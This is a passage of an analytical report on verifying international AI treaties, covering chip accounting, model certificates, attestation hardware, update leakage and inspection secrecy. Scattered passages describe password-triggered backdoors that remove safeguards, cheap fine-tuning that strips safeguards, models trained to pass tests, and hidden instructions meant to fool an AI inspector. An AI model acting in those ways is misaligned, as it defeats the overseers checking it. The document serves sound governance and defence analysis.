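Chip accounts would still be useful at a later stage. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them and a bigger one to train a model with those that work. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. Someone who had found a better algorithm on 8 hidden chips would then risk discovery by using it in a large declared data centre. A secret data centre would escape this check, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

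For the research itself, he relies mostly on watching people. Of the 28 mechanisms he lists, he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. He also guesses that if the research became a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. All of this depends on AI research needing skilled people. Once AI systems can do the research, hidden chips would matter much more, because a secret project would need only chips and a capable model, with no staff who might talk to an inspector.

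### A pause while the stock of chips grows

Even a perfect count would not keep a pause stable if both sides kept buying chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but continue to add compute. The follower starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement on the first day. Catching up takes longer than the initial lag because the follower had been making most of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

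In the model, compute doubles every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the more chips a cheat can use, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. The gap between the two countries' AI models stays the same during the pause, so an inspector who compared only those would not notice that the leader had less and less time to respond.

Gan then asks how much monitoring it would take to keep both countries honest. In the main example, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1. If the other country catches the cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1. Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught is at least p, where

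p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5

This gives p = 0.32. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to achieve the same 32 per cent, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. In the example, that budget is enough until the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
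|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The dates are illustrative. Gan chose the values that the countries attach to each outcome, and says that no evidence guides some of them. The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. With the catastrophe risks from the scenario on which the model is based, the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worthwhile in the model, but about two-thirds of cheats would still succeed, which few governments would regard as adequate. A 90 per cent chance of detection at the start of the pause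 would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

The catch-up time would shrink as long as the stock of chips keeps growing, so this conclusion is more robust than the dates. Actual growth is somewhat slower than Gan assumed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the catch-up time would shrink more slowly.

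An agreement could stop the clock in Gan's model by freezing the stock of chips as well as the AI models. Chip accounting would work well for checking such a freeze, since inspectors would need to know only how many chips the factories made and where they went, not how they were used. The Pause Button proposal already includes limits on production. A freeze on chips would have a major drawback, because the same chips run the AI services that people use every day.

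### How long the accounts would hold

Chip accounting would work best for detecting the largest secret projects. A secret training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and 50 megawatts. Inspectors with access to sales records, power data and satellite images would have a fair chance of finding it, but little chance of finding the 320 chips needed for 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the same time.

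If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a capability that takes the larger run today will take only the smaller one in about four years. If it improves 10-fold a year, that will happen in two years. An effective ban on research would lengthen this period, although a developer might be able to break the ban with a handful of hidden chips. On-chip meters would not lengthen the period much even if they arrived in the early 2030s, because a secret developer could keep using older chips without them.

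## Can a certificate hold for software that is copied and constantly revised?

A certificate can identify a model file exactly, and a cooperative data centre can show that it is running that file. It is much harder for the certificate to cover copies that other people run, or the next version, which may appear within weeks. Nuclear inspectors have neither problem with a reactor, because nobody can duplicate one overnight and its design changes little over decades.

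### A theft that leaves nothing missing

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in a little over 13 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector who took an inventory the next morning would find no files or chips missing.

Diverting 8 kg of plutonium leaves the stock 8 kg short, and turning the metal into bomb parts then takes at least a week. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place and can use the copy as soon as it is loaded onto suitable chips. Accountancy can't detect this kind of theft, so guards would have to rely on monitoring the routes by which a copy could leave, as the IAEA does for nuclear material with seals and cameras.

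*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from MIRI, describes a proposal to slow the theft of model weights by capping how much data can leave a data centre. The cap could be low because the text a model produces is tiny compared with its weights. By the survey's figures for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, 16 chips write about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at up to 17 bits each. A centre with 100,000 such chips would therefore send out about 106 megabits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte file of weights would take 21 hours to leave. But the survey cites early research suggesting that a thief could compress the file to about one bit per weight, which would cut the time to less than three hours.

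A cap also depends on the data centre's owner wanting to stop the theft. Under a treaty, the owner's government might be the thief and could have someone carry the file out on a disk.

Any rule about how a model is used depends on knowing where every copy runs. Scher and Thiergart list four ways to find this out and rate the feasibility of each as medium. The times are their November 2024 estimates of how long development would take.

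| Method | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights in the data centre that trained the model | 1–5 years | Security has to work against the centre's own staff and government |
| Encrypt the weights so that only listed chips can read them | 2–4 years | A skilled attacker could extract a chip's key |
| Run one essential layer of the model in a monitored centre | 1–5 years | The owner could train a substitute for that layer |
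| Allow nearly all AI chips to run only approved models | 2–6 years | Fails if the model runs on consumer hardware |

Publishing the weights rules out the first three methods. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it without the developer's knowledge, and no authority can recall the copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by 2025, many of them modified versions of others. A certificate for a published model would describe the file on the developer's page but provide little information about what people had done with their copies.

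Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. The same paper cites a 2024 experiment that did so with ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. The experiment used OpenAI's paid service for customizing a closed model, so keeping the weights secret does not prevent the removal of safeguards if customers can retrain the model. European guidelines place duties on people who modify a model only if the modification is significant, and changes this small fall well below that level.

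An authority would therefore have to judge a model before publication and assume that somebody will remove every safeguard. Few very capable models would pass.

### What exactly has been certified

The usual way to identify a file is by its hash, a short code calculated from its contents. SHA-256, a common standard formula, produces a 256-bit code for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to make a different file with that hash. An authority could put the hash on the certificate, and anyone with the file could check that it matches.

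*Attestable Audits* (2025) shows how to link a model's hash to a test result. The test runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The environment signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. When someone later loads a model for use, the environment recalculates the model's hash and stops if it does not match the one in the record.

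If a developer changes even one weight, the model's hash changes and no longer matches the one on the certificate. This happens whether a fine-tuning run corrects the model's spelling or removes its safeguards. It also happens with quantization, in which developers store each weight less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. *Attestable Audits* addresses this by having the environment do the conversion itself and sign a record linking the two hashes. The record proves where the smaller file came from, but not that it behaves the same way.

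The hash can also stay the same while the risk changes. Without changing the weights, a developer might give a model new instructions, let it send email and run programs, or switch off the software that monitors it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, lists new tools, tasks, users and permissions among the changes that can make a safety claim lapse without any obvious failure.

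The certificate should therefore cover a package that includes the weights, the standing instructions, the filters, the tools and the permitted use. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that does part of this by signing a record that ties each output to the weights, the instructions and the input. A package also suits assurance cases, which are about a stated use. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that its developer may use for AI research but not to run a pharmaceutical company.

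Even an unchanged package does not always behave the same way. Chips process requests in batches, and a different batch causes tiny differences in rounding. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) found that re-batching alone changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of a model's replies in open-ended chat. An inspector who repeated a test and got a different answer could not conclude that the developer had swapped the model. The certificate would have to state how often a model behaves in a given way, rather than what it will reply to a given question.

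### How many certificates a year

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by June it also had Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Three models in about three months would be twelve a year. A more cautious guess is four a year for each leading company. If there were ten such companies, the top of Belfield's range, the authority would face 40 new models a year.

Developers also change models between major releases. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often do this after outside evaluators finish testing and before customers get access. The next table assumes that a review takes one team eight weeks, so a team can do six or seven a year.

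| What needs a certificate | Reviews a year | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each new model, before release | 40 | 7 |
| Each new model, before staff use and again before release | 80 | 13 |
| Each company's package, after every weekly update | 520 | 80 |

An authority could perhaps hire 80 teams, but that would not solve the delay. By the time a team finished its eight-week review of a weekly update, the company would have made eight more.

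The IAEA used to receive 180 days' notice of a plant's design and found that too short, yet a company with quarterly releases could bring out two models in that time. Inspectors can now plan safeguards during the years a plant is under construction, and afterwards they mostly check that nobody has altered it. The agency can cover more than 1,300 sites partly because it does not have to start again at each one every few months.

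### Chips that run only certified models

Attestation would let a government check remotely which model a machine was running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a procedure in which the checker sends the machine a random number. A protected part of the processor hashes the loaded software and signs the hash and the number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The checker verifies the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved software. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old reply.

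Some prototypes also block models that fail a check. *AttestLLM* (2025) does this on personal devices, for models with billions of weights. A timer triggers checks on randomly chosen layers while the model runs, and the device resets itself if one fails.

Companies already sell attestation for cloud computing, but a treaty needs a version that withstands tampering by a government with the chips in its own laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says this still requires research and development. As of April 2026, it reported that attestation on AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, although the largest models need many. It also notes that researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, an earlier trusted execution environment. A rival government might not trust the chips' manufacturer, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)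 proposes using equipment outside the chips to record the traffic into and out of a cluster.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design, known as flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and could also be set to destroy the chip. The second processor could enforce rules, such as requiring an unexpired licence for large computations. Its software might need an update every three months for the chip to keep working, and a group of states could jointly control changes to the rules.

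FlexHEG is the best answer to copying, because weights would leave a chip only in encrypted form and only approved devices could decrypt them. A thief could still take the file in 13 minutes but could not run it. The protection would cover only models that had never existed outside the system, which excludes any whose weights are already public.

Nobody has built a flexHEG that is ready for this. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the devices "conceptual", and Petrie and colleagues say the necessary security and verification methods "could take several years". Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024. They judged that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but by April 2026 the idea was still at the research stage. Purely cryptographic proofs would avoid the need for new hardware, but they are not yet practical. IFP's *Faster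 AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes them as "egregiously expensive" for AI.

A finished device would enforce certificates but could not determine which models deserve them. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip running a search for security flaws cannot detect whether its user intends to repair or exploit them. They also doubt that engineers can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check.

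The larger gap is chips outside the verification system. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect controls to keep working for chips that inspectors know about, but think finding hidden chips will become intractable as violations need less hardware. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent, in a search limited to large sites.

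Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. Together, those chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the trillion-weight model, and at Llama's speed they would generate about 86 million tokens a day. That could support a team of hackers but would not serve a country's businesses. Certificates enforced by hardware would therefore control mass deployment much better than small-scale secret use.

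### Room for permitted changes

Regulators already accept that some products will change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers describe modifications in advance, and the EU's AI Act exempts certain planned changes from a new assessment. Both rules rely on developers being able to show that an update changed only what it was supposed to. Usama and Qadir tested whether developers can show this for language models.

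In one scheme, the developer first writes down which kinds of questions an update should affect and publishes a hash of the description, so that nobody can change it later without being noticed. After training, the old and new models answer the same questions. Every changed decision outside the declared area counts as leakage. The checker does not need to know the right answers, because the test only compares the two models.

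A limit on total change would not work, because a useful update is meant to change something. One update in the study had a declared area covering 8.9 per cent of questions, and it changed 23.7 per cent of the decisions there. Those changes alone amount to 2.1 per cent of all decisions (0.089 × 0.237), so a 1 per cent limit on total change would have rejected the update even if it had changed nothing outside its declared area.

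In practice, when developers used a common low-cost method to train a model for a new subject or policy, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the decisions that changed were inside the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9 per cent of decisions on other subjects. The update would have passed an ordinary test because average accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, yet 7.7 per cent of decisions on those subjects had switched between right and wrong.

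Usama and Qadir also reduced leakage by training the model during the update to keep its old decisions on a range of other questions. For several types of update, leakage fell to between a third and a seventh of its previous level. They could then use a few hundred to a few thousand questions to certify that an update leaked no more than 5 per cent. But this worked only where the model chose between set options, and they could not certify any update for open-ended chat, which is how most people use these models.

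Small allowances also add up. If each update may change 5 per cent of decisions outside its area, four updates could change 20 per cent, and 20 weekly updates could change all of them. Under a treaty, a developer could also cheat deliberately by training a model to drop its safeguards when a user enters a secret password. This would hardly affect answers to ordinary questions, so it would not show up as leakage.

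A mathematical proof could keep a certificate valid through some revisions by covering a range of weights in advance. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far each weight can move before a required property might fail. If the safe range for a weight is 0.47 to 0.52 and an update would set it to 0.55, the software sets it to 0.52 instead. Any update that stays within the ranges keeps the guarantee, whatever data the developer used, so the property doesn't need to be checked again.

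The method is a long way from covering a leading model. Its demonstrations used small image classifiers and programs that detect hate speech or judge the tone of reviews. It guaranteed accuracy on an earlier task, which is much easier to define than safety. The calculated limits also become looser as networks grow, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no freedom to change.

### Rechecking only what changed

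Updates are much less likely to invalidate a proof about a gatekeeper. In the chemical tank example, the proof did not depend on how the AI system chose its actions, so the developer could replace that system every day without affecting the proof. Only a change to the gatekeeper, the specification or the tank would require a new proof, which a computer could check automatically. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same idea to assurance cases. If an updated component still meets its agreed "contract" with the rest of the system, reviewers may need to re-examine only that component.

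Software can help keep assurance records current. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper about military systems that receive weekly updates, recommends a tool called the Evidential Tool Bus, which produces a new, dated record after each patch. The record shows an authority what changed and why, but somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a successful update is not evidence that the system is still safe. It finds that direct evidence for automatic recertification of constantly updated systems "remains sparse", at least for AI that predicts the physical world.

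### Expiry dates and approved developers

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, hold extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for daily changes.

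Expiry dates are useful because they require the developer to submit new evidence without the authority having to prove that anything has gone wrong. They also create work for the authority, which would face 160 renewals a year if ten companies each had four models in service and renewed every certificate quarterly. On ordinary chips, a model would keep running after its certificate expired. FlexHEG licences could stop it, but many governments would be reluctant to let foreigners switch off systems that their hospitals or armies relied on.

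Approving developers instead of models would reduce the work most. An authority could inspect ten companies thoroughly each year and let them release updates under agreed procedures. This suits the pace of AI better than any certificate for a fixed file. Reviewers could reserve full assessments for big changes, such as a new model or access to powerful tools. However, a careful company can still produce a dangerous model by mistake, and its procedures would not control how a stolen copy is used. Rivals would also need to know that the company followed its procedures when the auditors were away.

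### Checking how a developer trained a model

Governments could agree on a behaviour specification, a set of principles that every model must follow, such as refusing to help anyone break the treaty. Scher and Thiergart rate this as "Medium (but maybe very difficult)" and estimate it would take "1–100? years". The range is so wide because they are unsure whether anyone can make very advanced AI follow such principles reliably. They thought a few years of intensive research might be enough for the models of 2024. They estimate 3 to 15 years for provably safe AI, the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues favour.

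In their view, testing the finished model would not be enough, because tests cannot yet show what a model is inclined to do and a developer could train the model to pass them. Inspectors would instead repeat parts of the training run to check the developer's record of it. They would search the record for the agreed principles and for hidden passwords, then use attestation to confirm that the model in service came from that run. This last step needs an estimated 1 to 4 years of development and may need new chips.

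Cheating would be hard to prevent even then, because a government could secretly retrain its copy of the software. Most research on making a model's safeguards hard to remove assumes an attacker with less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for the original training. Scher and Thiergart think a government that could hide the work might use more computing power than the original training did.

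They believe similar methods could eventually verify that a developer was following an approved safety case. Most of the technology is immature, so if governments needed such verification soon, inspectors would probably have to read the developers' code themselves.

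## Can inspectors check enough without learning secrets?

An inspector who reads a developer's code to check that it complies with a treaty also learns how to build the model. This problem is milder for nuclear inspectors, who can weigh and sample a plant's uranium without studying the design of its centrifuges. Counting AI chips would also reveal little. Checking what the chips computed, or what a model can do, would reveal far more, and engineers have not finished most of the technology that could hide the information inspectors don't need.

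### How nuclear inspectors protect secrets

Safeguards agreements limit both what the IAEA may ask for and what it may pass on. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency should request only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974) includes the standard confidentiality clause, which requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and allows it to give details only to its Board and to staff who need them for safeguards work. The 1965 rules, reprinted in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), already restricted what staff could disclose.

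A state can reject any inspector the agency proposes or withdraw its approval later. The agency then has to propose someone else, although it can take repeated refusals to the Board if they obstruct inspections. This lets a government keep out suspected spies, but it also lets it exclude highly skilled inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

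The Additional Protocol adds managed access, in which the state and the agency agree on how inspectors can visit a sensitive place without learning its secrets. Staff might cover equipment, switch off screens and put away papers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. These arrangements must not stop the agency from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. Inspectors with limited access can still miss a violation. If one of 50 rooms contains something forbidden and inspectors may enter 10 at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of choosing that room.

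Sometimes the measurement itself would give away the secret, since a detailed radiation reading from a warhead can reveal its design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing such information. Their instrument would measure a closed container, compare the readings with agreed thresholds for the type and mass of plutonium, and show inspectors only a green or a red light. The difficulty was assuring the host that the instrument stored nothing else, while assuring inspectors that the host had not rigged it to show green. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

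### What an AI inspector would see

The equivalent of the closed container would be a data centre, where the same chips may serve customers, a company's researchers and an intelligence agency. Checks reveal more as they get closer to the model itself.

| Question | What inspectors would need | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there, and where? | Inventories, serial numbers, site visits | Possible military targets, and how quickly the state could expand its AI work |
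| How large was a training run? | Records of chip use, network traffic, power readings | How often the developer runs experiments, and what slows it down |
| Did the run follow approved methods? | Training code and data | The developer's best techniques |
| What can the model do? | The weights, or unrestricted use of the model | The finished product |

The last row has no close nuclear parallel. An inspector cannot enrich uranium just from having seen an enrichment plant, but anyone who takes a copy of a model's weights has the model. Code is nearly as sensitive, because it can reveal a new technique that a rival with enough chips could use immediately.

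### Access that reassures also exposes

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this kind of problem explains why arms control is so rare. A state wants to see enough of its rival's activities to be sure the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they cannot make a deal, even when an arms limit would benefit both. The problem is worst where a state cannot check from a distance and where permitted and forbidden work go on in the same building.

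In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. An underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but also opportunities for spying. The two governments never settled the difference, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

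In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. He considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He places AI between missile silos, which satellites can see and which have no civilian use, and biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large computing cluster is as visible as a silo, but its use is as ambiguous as the tank's.

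Daley's main claim is that better monitoring of AI can make agreement harder. Suppose a company reports only how much computing it does each week. A rival's analysts could combine these figures with satellite images, hiring and published papers to estimate when the next model is due. Better AI would help them do this, and they could also use it on reports they had stored years earlier. The company's government would expect this and release less. The rival would then be less sure that the company was complying, and opponents of the agreement at home would call it unverifiable and demand more access. Granting that access would increase the fear of spying.

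This is a plausible mechanism, but Daley has no measurements of how strong it is. A rival can study satellite images and job advertisements without a treaty, so only the information that a treaty adds should count against the treaty. A count of chips may add very little, though access to training code would add a great deal.

Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate information about compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what else they see. The inspected country should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The green light on the plutonium detector is a simple example. For AI, Daley wants a technical body to test how much information each device leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. He says researchers have reduced leakage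 in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody knows whether a whole system could withstand a hostile state. He also recommends joint tests before governments fix their positions, as scientists did for the nuclear test ban, though that work took two decades.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out the most detailed plan for letting inspectors check compliance without learning secrets. Its six layers range from features inside the chips to whistleblowers.

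| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the programs and data they used | Flaws could mean replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and other readings show whether the declared work explains all the activity | Small violations are lost in measurement error |
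| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | A government can use a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other, as they do now | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The personnel layers are nearly ready. They also expose fairly little, because employees already know their company's secrets. Inspectors could show them what the company declared and ask only whether it was true. Until AI does most of the work, large projects will have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini models.

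The technical layers rely on computers that can examine secret data but release only the result. One method is confidential computing, which runs the tests in a chip's trusted execution environment. The developer supplies its encrypted model, the inspectors supply their encrypted tests, and the chip decrypts both only for a program that both sides have read. The signed result can be as short as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

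The chip is the weak point. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in this technology and a related one, counting both its own versions and those of its competitor AMD. A government with its own laboratories could probably find more.

An alternative is a "trusted cluster", a small data centre run jointly by the two sides. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, so they can trust the results. The developer's side controls the building, blocks radio signals, and searches people on their way out, so it knows how much information leaves. The cluster could run safety tests on a model or repeat random parts of a training run to check the developer's records.

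Limiting the output of inspectors' tests protects weights much better than ideas. Suppose hostile inspectors could choose their questions freely and got 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day, each worth one bit. Copying a one-terabyte model would take them about 22 million years, but copying a two-kilobyte description of a valuable new technique, which is only 16,000 bits, would take 16 days. So the developer would also have to restrict which parts of its data the tests could read. But if the developer saw all the questions in advance, it could prepare its model to pass.

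A single bit is also of little use when the answer is "fail", because inspectors would want to know why. Baker and his four co-authors suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then run more tests, and then let the tests release more detail. As a last resort, inspectors would read the code themselves, which would end the secrecy. A developer with something to hide could delay at each stage, and an innocent one might have to reveal secrets to show that it had complied.

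They found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheaters could evade the verification layers based on chips, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a company wants to prove that a particular model produced an answer, while keeping the weights secret. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the company to those weights. It then expresses the model's calculation as equations and claims to have numbers that satisfy them all. The proof system turns any false claim into a mismatch between two polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the checker picks one of p possible points at random, the chance of missing a false claim is at most d/p. Many systems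 use a p of about 2<sup>256</sup>, which makes that chance negligible.

Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated in 2025 that producing one multiplied the computing required by about 500,000. One system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At its normal rate of 668 tokens a second with the same model, the chip would have produced about 536,000 tokens in that time.

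That estimate assumed that the pass covered one token, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that it covered a prompt of 2,048 tokens. At 40 per cent of its top speed, the same chip would need about 0.4 seconds to process such a prompt normally, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long. Xia and colleagues put the figure for one step of fine-tuning at about 1,000. That is far lower than 500,000, but at that ratio, proving a $100 million training run would still cost about $100 billion.

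Inspectors could ask for proofs of only a random sample of steps. As with dummy chips, a sample of 230 would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a developer who had falsified 1 per cent of all steps. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computing as running it, those proofs would use as much computing as 230,000 ordinary steps, or 23 per cent of a run of a million steps.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to sample. Before training, the developer would publish codes that commit it to its data, method and starting weights. During training, it would publish further codes for its intermediate results, and an inspector's device would record a code for the traffic between machines. The inspector would then pick steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove that the results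 matched all the codes. The paper estimates that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, mostly because the chips would have to do every calculation in the same order each time.

Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. Their design also does not cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models depend on at least one of these.

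Proofs about a model's answers may arrive sooner. In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable announced a system that handles 53 tokens a second, fast enough for ordinary use, on one H100 with Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company had not named its proof method or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test, and rival governments would need both. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sells such proofs, and it rates the method as still requiring research and development.

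### Letting the auditors in now

Choussat and Khoja think governments need not wait for any of this. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026), they propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. Inspectors could walk around laboratories and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring equipment is in place.

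People with this much access could enforce rules that no chip meter can. They could see, for example, whether a company was letting AI systems design their own successors, or which skills it was training a model to improve. Choussat and Khoja believe this access could support years of slower development while engineers built less intrusive verification methods.

They accept that the inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argue that little would change because employees move between companies and determined governments can bribe insiders or hack networks. That is a fair point about techniques, but an inspector with a legal right to read all of a company's files has more access than a spy who steals some of them, and companies can still improve their security against spies.

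The argument also overlooks the danger Coe and Vaynman emphasise, which is less about lost profits than about revealing weaknesses an enemy could use. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if either country refused inspections, the other could slow it down by sabotaging suppliers, corrupting training data or attacking its chips. Former inspectors would know where these were most vulnerable.

One precedent is the START treaties, under which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. This was a form of managed access, because the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape. The precedent supports letting foreign inspectors into very sensitive places, but not letting them read everything there.

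China would probably refuse verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper published in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues judge that China "cannot accept" such access. They add that the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry through a treaty, and that these two obstacles make an enforceable agreement politically untenable for now. The paper discusses China's position only briefly and cites no Chinese source for it. The objection must also be weaker for the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, although their training methods may still be secret.

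If the judgement is right, it rules out whole-lab inspection but not a trusted cluster that releases only a pass or fail result. Wilkinson and colleagues also think a serious AI crisis could make governments accept what they now reject, and Choussat and Khoja are counting on a similar shock. After such a crisis, governments might accept intrusive inspections before the technology for discreet checks was ready.

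### Inspectors who can understand what they see

Access helps inspectors only if they can interpret what they see. An IAEA inspector can measure plutonium without being able to run the plant that made it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that judging an AI model's capabilities is different, because the inspector has to be as capable as the model.

Inspectors do not always need the expertise to build what they check. They can count chips or check a proof without being brilliant engineers, and they can often confirm that a computer program works even if they could not have written it. They need that expertise most for the question that matters most to a treaty, which is whether a model can do something dangerous, because tests cannot yet rule that out.

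People with the right skills are expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, about 4 to 38 times as much. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates recruit from fields with fewer well-paid alternatives. The chemical weapons inspectorate already loses experienced people because it makes staff leave after seven years.

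Governments could afford to close the gap. If each team had five people, at $1 million a person per year, the 13 teams needed to review every new model twice would cost $65 million a year. The 80 teams needed for weekly updates would cost $400 million, almost three times the 2025 budget of the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. Companies spend far more than that on AI, but no international civil service pays its technical staff this much.

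More expert inspectors would also make the secrecy problem worse. Someone who could recognise a forbidden training method could also remember a valuable one, and might later work for a competitor. Less expert inspectors would take away fewer secrets but miss more violations. A treaty could ban inspectors from joining AI companies for some years, but the inspecting agency would then have to pay them even more.

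AI systems might do some of the inspecting instead. They could read a developer's code, report only whether it broke a rule, and then have their memory wiped, which is impossible with a person. Scher and Thiergart rate this as moderately feasible and estimate it would take one to four years to develop. A developer might hide instructions in the files to fool the AI inspector, so the inspector would need much better defences against manipulation than current models have. It would also have to be capable enough to judge the most advanced models, and the two governments would have to agree on whose model to trust.

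## What does detection achieve when a state resists?

Detecting a violation gives other governments time to respond, but inspectors cannot make them use that time well. North Korea and Iran both resisted the IAEA, and in each case its findings gave diplomats years to respond. An AI inspectorate might give governments only days of warning, or none.

### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

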